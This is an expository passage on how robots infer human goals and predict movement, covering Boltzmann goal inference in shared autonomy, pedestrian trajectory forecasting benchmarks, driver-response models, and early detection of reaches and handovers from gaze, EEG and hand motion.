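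In the 2024 block-word study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fitted a similar planner to the observers' guesses, and a β of 1 fitted best out of values from ¼ to 4. On a scale where 1 means identical guesses, the overlap between their program's guesses and people's was 0.35, below the 0.44 between two halves of the observers. The simpler Boltzmann model probably loses little accuracy for a short reach across a clear table, where planning is easy.

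### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Some recent systems compare directions instead of computing a cost-to-go. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) give each push a cost of 0.7 times its angle away from the goal plus 0.3 times its difference from the ideal strength. They fitted those weights, and a β of 10, to 1,968 recorded cursor movements. On 194 other movements, the system identified the right goal 74.6% of the time a quarter of the way along the path, 91.2% halfway and 98.7% at three-quarters.

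Fu and colleagues use a probability proportional to $e^{\beta(\cos\theta + 1)}$, where θ is the angle between the user's push and the movement the robot would make for that goal. The choice of formula matters when mugs are close together. Suppose the directions to the tea and the coffee are 30 degrees apart, and the user pushes straight at the tea with the ideal strength. With a β of 10 and even starting odds, the first formula gives the tea a probability of 97.5%. The cosine formula gives it 79%, because cosines barely change at small angles.

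Neither score shrinks when the robot reads the joystick more often, so one long push can count as dozens of separate pieces of evidence. Farhadi and colleagues smooth the probabilities over time and adjust them to match how often the system was right on recorded data. Fu and colleagues average the input over one second and cap each goal's probability at 95%. The cap also helps when she changes her mind. With the odds from the three-push example, two pushes to the right would bring the tea from 95% down to 26%, however often she had pushed left before.

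Farhadi and colleagues also train the inference together with the program that decides how much to help, so the belief shifts towards whatever makes the help succeed. This may improve the help, but the belief is no longer purely an estimate of what the person wants.

A system can learn from recordings instead of relying on hand-written costs. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) describes a system that learns a separate controller for each goal from several operators' demonstrations, then compares the user's input with what each controller would do. Comparing direction alone proved too sensitive to noise, so the system combines it with a smoother measure that reacts more slowly to a change of goal. The system in *Robot Trajectron V3* (2026) predicts the intended movement from recent motion and the surroundings, and treats the joystick command as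 a noisy measurement of that movement. It gives the prediction more weight when the joystick is noisier.

*Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that can see where a person is but not which action they took, so it adds up the probabilities of all the actions that could have brought them there. Its model of the person is also simpler than the Boltzmann model. The person takes the best action with probability *q* and otherwise picks at random among all the actions. With three pushes and a *q* of 0.5, the best push has a probability of 67% and the others 17% each, so one push to the left gives an 80% probability that the person wants the tea. In this model, a disastrous push is as likely as a slightly wasteful one. To save time during the task, the researchers train the robot's responses beforehand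 on many kinds of simulated human behaviour.

Other researchers have widened what a robot can infer. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), each candidate goal is a short program that can specify subgoals, their order and where things should go. The system scores each program by how well it explains the person's actions, assuming the person plans with limited rationality. *AutoToM* (2025) also automates the choice of human model by proposing and adjusting hidden variables, such as the person's beliefs. It targets question-answering benchmarks, not robots.

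Fu and colleagues' system gets its candidate goals from a language model. It keeps requesting suggestions until no more than 5% of them have come up only once, then drops those and bases the starting odds on how often each of the others appeared. If the user's push points more than 90 degrees away from the movement for every candidate, the robot stops helping and the language model uses the mismatch in its next round of suggestions. This check would miss the sugar bowl behind the tea mug, because a push towards the bowl is also a push towards the mug.

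## Choosing between rational-agent models and learned forecasters

Inverse planning starts with what a person might want and works out which movements would make sense. A designer can instead leave goals out and train a *trajectory forecaster*, a model that learns from recordings of movement to predict future positions. At the table with the two mugs, a forecaster could take the last second of the woman's reach and predict where her hand will be half a second later, without representing whether she wants tea or coffee.

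Hoffman and colleagues describe a trade-off between Bayesian goal models and neural networks. Bayesian goal models have explicit assumptions, which make them easy to interpret but dependent on the designer's choices. Neural networks require fewer assumptions about how people behave and are more accurate than the basic goal models, but they need a lot of good data, which is hard to collect from people working with robots.

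| | Rational-agent model | Trajectory forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Little or none, if the designer can write down the goals and costs | Hours to hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded movement |
| Unfamiliar situations | Works out a new sensible route, as long as the costs still apply | Depends on how closely the new place resembles the recordings |
| The robot's own actions | Can calculate how someone with a given goal would respond | Needs recordings of people responding to similar actions |
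| Speed | From 50 updates a second with a simple cost formula to minutes per step in a hard maze | Tens of milliseconds on a graphics processor for recent pedestrian models |
| Interpretability | A designer can read off the goal and costs behind a prediction | A designer usually cannot trace a prediction to a reason |

### Training and scoring a forecaster

Most research on forecasters concerns pedestrians, and much of it uses the ETH-UCY benchmark, a set of video recordings of people walking in five places. Researchers train a forecaster on four of the places and test it on the fifth. The forecaster receives eight positions covering 3.2 seconds and predicts the next 12, covering 4.8 seconds. Training typically adjusts a network to reduce the squared distance between the predicted and recorded positions.

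They report two errors. The average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, averaged over all the steps. The final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last step. For predicted positions $\hat p_t$ and actual positions $p_t$ over *T* steps:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat p_t - p_t \rVert \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat p_T - p_T \rVert$$

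Suppose a forecaster predicts the next three positions of a pedestrian drifting towards the kerb, and is wrong by 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0 metres. The average displacement error (ADE) is 0.5 metres and the final displacement error (FDE) is 1.0 metre.

Many forecasters produce 20 possible paths, and the benchmark scores only the one closest to the actual path. A robot cannot choose that way, because it has to act before it knows which path is right. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore also report, in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, an error that weights each path by its predicted probability, which penalises a forecaster for being confident in a wrong path.

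### What a low average error can hide

Suppose 98 of 100 pedestrians carry on along the pavement and two turn into the road. One forecaster predicts that everybody will walk straight on. Its average error is 0.2 metres for the 98 and 2 metres for the other two, or 0.24 metres overall. Another forecaster predicts both turns to within 0.3 metres but has an average error of 0.25 metres for everyone else. Its overall error is 0.25 metres, so it ranks lower, although a car using it would be much safer. Datasets that label whether each pedestrian means to cross test more directly whether a forecaster can predict crossings.

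The mugs have the same problem on a smaller scale. If people in the recordings reach left for the tea half the time and right for the coffee the other half, the single path with the lowest expected squared error runs between the mugs. With the mugs 10 centimetres apart, that forecast would end 5 centimetres from the correct mug every time. An error that small would look excellent in a table of results, but the forecast would not help the robot decide which handle to turn.

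### Constant velocity as a rival

*What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) compared the neural networks of the time with a rule that needs no training. The rule takes a pedestrian's latest movement and repeats it 12 times. On ETH-UCY, a dataset of 1,950 pedestrians, its error averaged 0.39 metres over the predicted path and 0.83 metres at the end of it. The best network that predicted a single path had errors of 0.44 and 0.91 metres.

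To compare the rule with networks that produce 20 paths, the researchers varied its direction at random, with a standard deviation of 25 degrees. Its average error fell to 0.28 metres, against 0.32 for the best of those networks, though that network was more accurate in three of the five places. Counting only the best of 20 paths is a lenient measure, because the random angles reduced the reported error by 28% without adding any information about pedestrians.

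The networks did badly partly because they had learned the layout of the places in the training data. People in the scene outside a hotel mostly walked up and down the image, while people in the other four scenes mostly walked across it. A simple network had an average error of 1.59 metres at the hotel. When the researchers trained it on movements instead of positions and randomly rotated the training paths, the error fell to 0.30 metres, slightly above the constant-velocity rule's 0.27 metres.

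The network did as well with only the latest movement as with the full history. Even telling it where the neighbouring pedestrians would actually walk did not reduce its average error. The researchers concluded that interactions are either too hard to predict or have little effect on the average. If they have little effect on the average, a few interactions could still matter a great deal.

In one illustrated scene, the constant-velocity rule made its worst prediction for a pedestrian who suddenly turned sharply. Schöller and colleagues say that nobody could have predicted the turn from past movement. A robot that took account of a doorway on that side might have given the turn some probability. Destinations matter over longer distances. In *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020), a model of the places where people tend to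 change direction included the right destination among its predictions 95% of the time, compared with 39% for constant velocity. The test was lenient because the model could list several destinations.

Later work has mostly confirmed that the rule works well for ordinary walking but poorly for the exceptions. Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp (2023), in *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving*, found that the rule approximates most cases well but misses some common pedestrian behaviour. Researchers interviewed in *Motion Prediction*, a page from MIRMI, a robotics institute in Munich, say that the last second of movement matters most. Some robots still use the rule. The one in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) applies it to people walking in straight lines.

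### Newer networks and new places

Networks have since become more accurate than constant velocity on ETH-UCY. *TrajEvo* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) compared recent networks with simple rules, then tested them on the Stanford Drone Dataset without retraining. The table gives average errors for the best of 20 predicted paths. The Stanford figures are in pixels and come from one of the five versions of each trained method.

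| Method | ETH-UCY (metres) | New dataset (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Program written by TrajEvo | 0.35 | 12.2 |
| EigenTrajectory (network, 2023) | 0.21 | 14.5 |
| Constant velocity with random angles | 0.47 | 16.3 |
| MoFlow (network, 2025) | 0.20 | 17.3 |
| Trajectron++ (network, 2020) | 0.31 | 46.8 |

MoFlow's error was less than half that of constant velocity on the familiar benchmark but slightly higher than constant velocity's on the new dataset, although its final positions were still closer. EigenTrajectory kept a modest lead over constant velocity. The networks' advantage therefore shrank a lot in a new place but did not disappear. Schöller and colleagues reported lower constant-velocity errors than these, probably partly because they also counted shorter paths, so it is safer to compare methods within a study.

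The most accurate method on the new dataset was a short program produced by TrajEvo, which has a language model write many forecasting programs, test them on recorded paths, and combine and revise the best ones. One program devotes ten of its 20 predicted paths to roughly straight walking, five to curves, three to avoiding other people and two to slowing down. This spread suits a test that counts only the best path. But people can read the program, and it runs in 0.65 milliseconds on one processor core, while the networks take 12 to 29 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

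More varied training data can also help networks cope with new places. In *OmniTraj*, Gao, Luan and colleagues (2025) assembled 859 hours of movement from 12 datasets and kept two of the datasets for testing. They gave their network the number of observations per second in each recording. Its average errors on the two unseen datasets were 70% and 74% lower than those of an earlier network that was also trained on several datasets.

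Some models learn about motion in general, without special training in pedestrian forecasting. The model in *Envisioning the Future, One Step at a Time* (2026) was competitive on ETH-UCY with networks trained for that benchmark. The model in *Schrödinger's Cat* (2026) was comparable with Social-LSTM, a network from 2016. That is a low standard, because Zhao and colleagues list an average error of 0.77 metres for Social-LSTM and 0.52 metres for constant velocity without random angles. The *Schrödinger's Cat* model did better after a little training on pedestrians.

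Crowded places with both cars and pedestrians remain difficult. A car most needs to predict the movements of pedestrians who come close to it, but in *A Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction Benchmark and Annotation Framework for Unstructured Scenes* (2026), Trajectron++ had much larger errors for such pedestrians than it has on the usual benchmarks.

### When people respond to the robot

A robot often needs to know how a person would respond to an action it is considering. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) gives the example of a car that never manages to merge because it treats other drivers as obstacles and does not expect them to make room.

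In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) compared ways of predicting how people respond to a robot. In their simulation, a robot car drives in the middle of three lanes, with trucks ahead in the middle and right lanes. A simulated human driver follows in the middle or left lane. The robot does best if it moves into the left lane in front of the human, who then slows down, and it loses time if it waits for the human to pass.

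One version of the robot modeled the driver as balancing a few aims, such as making progress, staying in lane and avoiding collisions, and had to learn only how much each aim mattered. Another version used a black-box neural network to predict the driver's actions from both cars' recent movements and the robot's plan. Both started with recordings of the human driving alone.

The goal-based robot could merge in front of the human without more data, because a driver who wants to avoid a collision will slow down. The black-box robot let the human pass, since nothing in its recordings showed a driver reacting to another car. Recordings of the human near a robot car moving at constant speed did not help. Letting the robot collect its own data did not help either, because it never pulled in front and never saw the driver make room. It matched the goal-based robot only after the researchers gave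 it examples of the best possible merge, and it then needed about ten times as much data. A robot that learned by trial and error, without predicting the driver, needed several orders of magnitude more data and still did worse.

This was an easy test for the goal-based robot, because the simulated driver behaved exactly as the robot assumed. The researchers therefore changed the driver in eight ways, including adding blind spots, making it plan less far ahead and making it panic when another car came close. The goal-based robot still did better at first. The black-box robot caught up in most cases but did not overtake it.

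Some of that success was luck. One of the altered drivers tried to stay in front of the robot car. The goal-based robot wrongly predicted that this driver would slow down, so it merged aggressively and earned more reward than the black-box robot. Its planner looked only a few steps ahead, and the wrong prediction happened to lead it to a move that increased its reward later. On a real road, the same mistake could cause a crash. The researchers expect black-box models to do better in general once they have enough suitable data.

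Newer forecasters can learn some of these responses from recordings. Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo, a self-driving car company, built a model that predicts eight road users together. It predicts each one's next move from what all of them, including Waymo's own car, have just done. But a human drove that car in all the recordings, so the model may be less reliable if the car does something a human driver would not.

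### Allowing for people's habits

Some designs still assume that people pursue a goal but relax the assumption that all their mistakes are random. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) describe someone who walks to work by a longer route four days in a row. A Boltzmann model given the destination still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, because it treats each detour as an independent random mistake.

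Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential rule to policies instead. A *policy*, π, gives the probability of each action in every situation, and the probability that a person has a particular policy is

$$p(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the total reward the policy can expect to earn. Good policies are more likely, but each person keeps to one policy, so what they have done before helps predict what they will do next. A separate setting controls how consistent people tend to be. Suppose there are two equally good routes. With the setting the researchers used, seeing someone take one route once raises the probability that they will take it again from 50% to 86%. Seeing it four times raises the probability to 95%. A Boltzmann model would stay at 50%.

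There are too many policies to list, so the researchers trained one neural network to generate varied policies that earn a good reward. They simulated 50,000 people with these policies, then trained a second network to predict each person's next action from all their earlier actions. The second network approximates the result of Bayes' rule without calculating the probability of every policy.

The researchers tested the method on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model's predictions were no better than chance. The new method did nearly as well as a network trained on other people's games, although it had less than three minutes of data on each player. Most of the recorded actions consisted of standing still, which made the Boltzmann model's results especially poor. When the researchers left those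 actions out, the model improved but still did worse than the other two.

The researchers also trained robot cooks to work with partners generated by each model. Those trained with the new method scored higher than those trained with the Boltzmann model, but the test partner was a program that imitated human players. Robots that could remember their partner's earlier actions did about as well as those that could not, so the benefit may have come more from practising with varied partners than from learning an individual's habits.

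The models in these tests were given the players' goals. In the mug example, a robot would have to infer the woman's goal and her habit together. If she keeps veering left, she may want the tea, or she may have a habit of veering left regardless of her goal.

### Using networks to infer the goal

A neural network can also approximate a belief about goals. The designer simulates thousands of reaches for the tea and the coffee, with different habits and tremors, and trains a network to predict the mug from the first part of each reach. If the training uses log loss, the network's output approaches the belief that Bayes' rule would give for those simulated people. The slow planning happens in advance, so the robot gets an answer quickly, but the accuracy of that answer depends on how realistic the simulated people are. If the designer has labelled recordings of real reaches, the network can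 be trained on those instead.

Language models are another source of knowledge about people, since they have learned from text describing what people do. In forecasting, they now come close to the best specialised networks. *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a language-based forecaster, LMTraj-SUP, with average and final errors of 0.22 and 0.32 metres on ETH-UCY, compared with 0.20 and 0.32 for MoFlow.

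In assistive robots such as Casper, language and vision-language models help infer the person's goal. Casper checks whether repeated answers agree, but this would not catch a model that was consistently wrong about someone with unusual habits. TrajEvo uses a language model only to write the program beforehand, so the robot doesn't need to run one while it works.

### Conditions that favour each choice

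A goal model suits a robot that has few recordings of people, a short list of likely goals and a job that depends on knowing the goal. It also suits a robot that will do things nobody has yet recorded people responding to. Two experiments with real people, summarised by Dragan, support this approach, as does the simulated merge. In an online game, 234 participants shared a route-planning task with a simulated robot that assumed they would follow the best joint plan. They finished significantly faster when the robot replanned after each stop the person reached than when it kept to the original plan. In a driving simulator, a robot car that expected people to respond sensibly to it earned more reward than one that treated them as obstacles. Neither experiment included a trained forecaster, which might have done better.

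A forecaster suits a robot with plenty of recordings from the kind of place where it will work, especially if it only has to keep out of people's way. The best evidence comes from Waymo, where Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models of different sizes on 447,000 hours of driving. Forecasts became steadily more accurate as the researchers used more computing power. When they adapted the models to drive a simulated car, the larger ones also failed less often. A failure meant causing a collision or making much more or less progress than the human driver had.

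Earlier studies often found that better forecasts did not lead to better driving. Those studies compared different kinds of model, whereas Baniodeh and colleagues changed only the scale. Their result therefore does not mean that the forecaster with the lowest error is always the best for driving. Few other designers have as much data as Waymo, whose recordings are about 500 times as long as the collection behind OmniTraj. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) notes that public movement data remains limited even when researchers combine datasets.

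A robot can also switch between methods. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system called APE that scores a learned forecaster and a rule-based one for each prediction and uses whichever scores higher. At the table, the robot could use a goal model to decide which mug's handle to turn and a forecaster to keep its arm away from the woman's hand.

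## Recognising a reach or a handover before it is finished

A reach across a table takes about a second. To turn the tea mug's handle towards the woman's hand before it arrives, the robot has to choose a mug within a few hundred milliseconds of her starting to move. Because she is reaching with her own hand rather than using a joystick, the robot has to rely on where her eyes and head point and how her arm and hand move.

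### What the body shows, and when

The eyes usually move before the hand. *Predicting user intent through eye gaze for shared autonomy* notes that people look at an object before they start moving to handle it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HumanCOIN*, cite experiments in which gaze also reached the point of contact before the fingers closed. A camera can see a turn of the head without special glasses, but head direction shows less precisely where someone is looking. On a table 60 centimetres away, a 10-degree error in the robot's estimate of head direction shifts the spot the person seems to face by 11 centimetres, about the distance between two neighbouring mugs.

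Once the hand moves, the robot can soon use its direction to tell apart possible targets on different sides of the table. The hand's speed helps when one object is behind another, because a hand slows down as it nears its target. The fingers also open and turn on the way to fit the object, so the robot can use hand shape to tell whether the person is reaching for a mug or the plate beside it, but not which of two identical mugs they want.

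Objects that are close together stay ambiguous for longer, partly because a reach starts slowly. In a common model of a smooth reach, the minimum-jerk curve, the fraction of the distance covered after a fraction τ of the time is

$$s(\tau) = 10\tau^3 - 15\tau^4 + 6\tau^5$$

After a third of the time, the hand has covered only 21% of the distance. If the mugs are 10 centimetres apart and she reaches in a straight line, the paths to them are 2.1 centimetres apart at that point. For two bins 30 centimetres apart, the gap is 6.3 centimetres. If her hand strays by two or three centimetres from one reach to the next, the robot can probably tell by then which bin she is reaching for, but it has to wait until about halfway through the reach to tell which mug.

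### Matching a reach to earlier ones

Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah (2015), in *Fast Target Prediction of Human Reaching Motion for Cooperative Human-Robot Manipulation Tasks*, predicted the target by comparing a new reach with recorded ones. Their program stretches or squeezes the recordings in time so that matching stages line up. For each target and each moment, it stores the average position of the hand and how much the recordings vary. During a new reach, it gives each target *g* a score after *K* readings:

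$$\text{score}(g) = \ln P(g) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln \mathcal{N}(x_k;\, \mu_{g,k}, \Sigma_{g,k})$$

Here $P(g)$ is the starting probability of the target, $x_k$ is the hand's position, and the bell curve $\mathcal{N}$ measures how well that position fits the stored average $\mu$ and spread $\Sigma$. Dividing by *K* prevents the 120 readings taken each second from counting as separate pieces of evidence.

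Suppose her hand stays 1 centimetre to the side of the usual path to the tea and 3 centimetres from the usual path to the coffee. If her recorded reaches have a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, even starting odds become 2.7 to 1 in favour of tea. If the standard deviation is 1 centimetre, the odds become 55 to 1. The method assumes only that she moves much as she did before, not that she moves efficiently or rationally.

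The researchers recorded 20 reaches of each kind with a motion-capture system. In one layout, four targets stood in a row, 25 to 30 centimetres apart, and the person reached for them from three starting positions, which made 12 kinds of reach. The table shows how often the program chose correctly on reaches it had not seen, with the exact fraction of the reach in brackets.

| Layout | Early | Near the middle | At 60% | At 80% |
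|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four targets in a row | 73% (20%) | 90% (43%) | 96% | 98% |
| Four targets in a 30 by 40 cm grid | 80% (17%) | 90% (54%) | – | – |
| Nine targets in a grid, with a hint about the next step | – | 71% (44%) | 79% | 90% |

An older method, which ignored the order of the readings apart from aligning them in time, got 57% right after 20% of the reach in the row layout. It had caught up by 60% of the reach, so the new method was more accurate only early on. When the program was wrong, it usually chose a target next to the right one.

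The paths to the nine targets often overlapped, so the program needed a hint about which part the person would fetch next. The researchers simulated hints of varying accuracy. Hints that were right more than 70% of the time raised the program's accuracy at the start of the reach by about 29% in the row and 144% in the nine-target grid. In the row, hints that were right only 10% or 20% of the time made the program perform worse than it did with no hint, even though random guessing among 12 kinds of reach would be right only 8% of the time.

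They then connected the program to a PR2, a two-armed research robot that shared a table with a person sorting parts into bins. The program watched each reach for 417 milliseconds and made one prediction, and the robot went to a bin other than the predicted one. The predictions were correct in 80% of 20 trials with the row and 70% of 20 trials with the grid. The researchers had chosen 417 milliseconds because they expected from the recordings that more than 80% of predictions would be right by then. A follow-up, *Fast Motion Prediction for Collaborative Robotics* (Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah, 2016), also reported 70% accuracy on the PR2, after 400 milliseconds.

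A library of recorded reaches is suited mainly to the task it was recorded for. *A multiple-predictor approach to human motion prediction* therefore combines matching against a library with two other predictors, one that projects the hand's current velocity forwards and one that uses the order of earlier steps. The system uses data from the task to learn which combination works best.

### Starting from gaze

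*Anticipatory Robot Control for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (Huang and Mutlu, 2016) describes a robot arm that served smoothies. Twenty-four customers wore eye-tracking glasses, read a menu of 12 fruits and asked aloud for five of them, one at a time. The robot tried to guess each fruit from the customer's gaze before the customer spoke, so that it could start early.

A classifier scored each fruit by how often the customer glanced at it, how long the first glance lasted, how long they looked at it in total, and whether they looked at it last. The researchers trained the classifier on 276 exchanges between people making sandwiches together. On those recordings, it picked the right ingredient 76% of the time, about 1.8 seconds before the spoken request.

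When used with the robot, the system correctly predicted the requested fruit for 67 of 120 requests, or 56%, compared with 8% to 13% for random guessing. In eight of the misses, the glasses registered no glance at any fruit, and in another 18 they registered glances only at other fruits. Some of those customers may have chosen their next fruit during the previous order. The system also made errors in tracking gaze. When customers looked at a named fruit during a check beforehand, it identified that fruit only 81% of the time, and it usually chose a neighbouring one when it was wrong.

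The arm moved part of the way towards the fruit it predicted, going further when its confidence was higher, and closed its gripper only after the customer had spoken. On average it grasped the fruit 6.3 seconds after the request, compared with 8.8 seconds for a version that waited for the request before moving. It took 5.4 seconds after a correct prediction. After a wrong one it still took only 7.4 seconds, partly because many wrong predictions were next to the right fruit. When the prediction was further off, it took 8.1 seconds, which was still faster than waiting, probably because the arm had already left its resting position.

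A wrong start was only a minor problem for the smoothie robot, but its customers kept their hands out of the way. At a shared table, a wrong start could put the arm where the person is about to reach. Eight customers said they preferred the robot that moved early, and two preferred the one that waited. One of those two found it "freaky" that the early-moving arm seemed to know what they wanted.

### Combining gaze and movement in neural networks

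Later systems use gaze and movement together. In their 2023 review, Hoffman and colleagues describe a robot by Choi and colleagues that takes an object after a person has put it down in a shared workspace. A neural network uses the pose of the person's arm and the point where their gaze meets the table to map where they are likely to put the object. The robot commits to a place only when the uncertainty in the map falls below a threshold, so it can decide early on a clear reach and wait on an ambiguous one, whereas the PR2 always decided after 417 milliseconds.

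*Gaze-Guided 3D Hand Motion Prediction for Detecting Intent in Egocentric Grasping Tasks* (He, Zhang and Stienen, 2025) uses a transformer, a network that can relate any earlier moment in a sequence to the next one, to predict how the hand will move and change shape. Its inputs are the hand's recent motion, the surrounding objects and gaze. Gaze helped most when the network had received only a few frames of movement, which is when the paths to nearby objects look most alike. The system is intended for people recovering movement in their arms, but the pilot study used healthy volunteers.

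The transformer in *Joint Prediction of Human Motions and Actions in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) predicts reaches to three target areas, each a cube 5 centimetres wide. It covers nine kinds of reach, three from the starting pose and six between the cubes. However, the reaches came from a simulated arm that followed the best path computed by a program, without hesitating or wandering as real people do. A network trained on them learns how an efficient arm moves, so the training data bring back the assumption of rationality.

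### Does she want to hand it over?

Many handover systems assume that a handover is coming and only work out the details. But a person who picks up a mug and reaches towards the robot may be handing over the mug or putting it down on the far side of the table.

Khanna, Rajabi and colleagues (2025), in *Early Detection of Human Handover Intentions in Human-Robot Collaboration*, designed an experiment in which handing over an object and putting it down began with identical movements. Fifteen people sat opposite a Baxter robot and picked up a sponge. In a third of the trials they handed it to the robot, in another third they put it down near the robot, and in the rest they put it down halfway to the robot for it to collect. The handover took place above that halfway point. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and a cap that recorded electrical activity in the brain (EEG), while a camera tracked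 their hands.

The researchers trained classifiers to separate handovers from the other two actions. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen handover gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-handover. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With a neural network, gaze reached an AUC of 0.80 within 1.75 seconds of the signal to start, and hand movement within 2.75 seconds. By then gaze had reached 0.90, a level hand movement never reached. EEG never reached 0.70 with the network, and with a simpler classifier it reached 0.75 only after 4.5 seconds.

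People began moving up to a second after the signal, so these times overstate how long each method needed after the hand had started. The comparison also favoured gaze somewhat, because the system recorded gaze 25 times a second and hand position only five times. A faster camera for tracking the hand might narrow the gap. Hand tracking also doesn't require the person to wear anything, while the other methods require glasses or a cap.

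### Signals before the hand moves

Brain activity changes before a voluntary movement, which makes EEG attractive for early prediction. Wu and colleagues describe a slow build-up that begins hundreds of milliseconds before the movement. According to *An EEG investigation on planning human-robot handover tasks*, people also seem readier to move when about to hand something to a robot than when about to act alone. Khanna and colleagues included the task with the halfway point because that comparison cannot separate the effect of a handover from the effect of working with a robot at all.

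Handovers differed from other actions when the data were averaged over many trials, but a robot has to decide on a single trial. Before the signal to start, EEG gave an AUC of up to 0.70 for some participants, but the timing varied from person to person and the method did not work reliably for the group. Gaze gave a little information at that stage. People spent about 15% of the time looking at the robot when preparing a handover and 10% when preparing to put the sponge down nearby, but the difference was not statistically significant. They mostly looked at the instruction screen.

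Combining gaze, EEG and hand tracking gave predictions slightly better than chance about a second before the signal. Hand tracking with EEG gave worse results than hand tracking alone. Participants had spent five seconds looking at an instruction telling them which action to perform, so they had more time to prepare than someone who spontaneously decides to pass a mug.

*Multimodal Movement Prediction Towards an Individual Assistance of Patients* summarises an earlier experiment on reaching by Novak and colleagues, in which the best predictors before movement were EEG and the electrical signals that eye movements produce. Once the arm was moving, eye tracking and muscle signals did best. HumanCOIN may help settle how much these signals add. It contains 10,000 hours of manipulation with gaze estimated from video, 2,000 hours that also include muscle signals, and 500 hours with EEG as well.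 Wu and colleagues say they have not yet tested whether the signals predict anything that the scene itself does not. If most people in a kitchen look at the kettle before making tea, a robot that can see the kettle may learn little from their eyes.

### Which object, where and when

If the woman is giving the robot something, the object is already in her hand. If she wants to receive something, the robot has to choose which object to hand her, and it can use her gaze and reach as evidence, as it does with the mugs.

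A robot can estimate where a handover will happen by repeatedly updating its prediction of where the person's hand will stop. Hoffman and colleagues describe a system that models the hand as if a spring were pulling it towards an unknown point, and revises its estimate of that point with each new observation. Another method, designed for assembly work, calculates the least curved path to each possible target and checks which path best matches the hand's current direction.

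Gaze helps with the timing, but its meaning depends on who started the exchange. *Anticipatory Gaze Dynamics in Human-to-Human Object Handover* (2024) analysed more than 3,600 handovers between people. Givers and receivers looked at the object and the meeting point differently, and their gaze also depended on what each person was doing. A robot that has learned only from handovers started by the giver may therefore misread a person who reaches out to ask for something.

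When the robot is the giver, it also has to decide when to let go. It can't tell this from gaze and arm movement, so it has to sense the receiver's grip and pull, as the handover robots described earlier do.

### When an early start pays off

A robot can save time by acting early, but it will also be wrong more often. Consider an illustrative case. A robot that starts towards a mug early is right 70% of the time and saves 0.4 seconds when it is right. If it starts late, it is right 95% of the time but saves only 0.1 seconds. A wrong start costs 0.8 seconds in either case. The expected savings are:

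$$\text{early: } 0.70 \times 0.4 - 0.30 \times 0.8 = 0.04 \text{ s}$$

$$\text{late: } 0.95 \times 0.1 - 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.055 \text{ s}$$

The late start is slightly better, so starting earlier does not always help, but a small change in accuracy would reverse this result. If early predictions were right 72% of the time, starting early would save 0.064 seconds and be the better choice. A test with 20 trials, like those on the PR2, is too small to distinguish 70% from 72%. The time lost to a mistake matters even more. If a wrong start wasted 0.4 seconds, the early start would save 0.16 seconds and the late start 0.075. The smoothie robot lost almost nothing by guessing wrong, so moving early made sense even though its predictions were right only 56% of the time.

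Letting go of a mug requires much more confidence than starting to move early. Suppose that releasing it promptly saves half a second and that a dropped mug takes a minute to clean up. The robot should then let go only if it is more than 99.2% sure that she has a firm hold, whereas it would break even at 67% in the early-start example. A single confidence threshold for the whole handover would make the robot either too slow to move or too quick to let go.

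### Unfamiliar people, lost signals and changes of mind

Most of these accuracy figures come from tests on people whose movements the system had already been trained on. Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah recorded their examples from the same person who later worked with the robot, and left building a library shared across several people to future work. Khanna and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each participant. Without such training, accuracy could be much lower for someone whose movements are unusual. *Towards a Gaze Informed Movement Intention Model* (2021) warns that a system that learns how to combine gaze and hand position would probably fail for people with disrupted movement unless the designers trained it for each user. The woman at the table has limited use of her arms, so average reaches by healthy volunteers may be a poor guide to hers.

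Sensors also fail, even in a laboratory. Khanna and colleagues had to leave two of their 15 participants out of the movement analysis because of hand-tracking problems, and two out of the EEG analysis. Blinks and head movements left gaps in the gaze data, which they filled by drawing a straight line between the readings on either side. A robot working live cannot do that, because it does not yet have the later reading. If a cereal box hides a person's hand from the robot's only camera, the robot has to keep using an old prediction or wait.

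Any method that averages over the whole reach is slow to detect a change of mind. Suppose the woman moves towards the tea for 50 readings, then switches to the coffee. If every reading is equally informative, she has to move towards the coffee for another 50 readings, or 417 milliseconds, before the scores are level again. A feint has the same effect. The PR2 could not have responded in any case, because it made a single prediction and acted on it. Huang and colleagues' workbench robot is better suited to these situations because it allows for a change of goal at every update.

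The robot's own movement can also spoil the prediction. If the arm swings towards the coffee while she is reaching for the tea, she may pull back or go around it, and her path will then look less like the recorded ones. The arm's movement may also influence what she chooses. One smoothie customer said that the arm reached for what they were looking at before they had decided. If that customer then asked for the same fruit, the experiment would have counted it as a correct prediction, even if the arm had influenced the choice.

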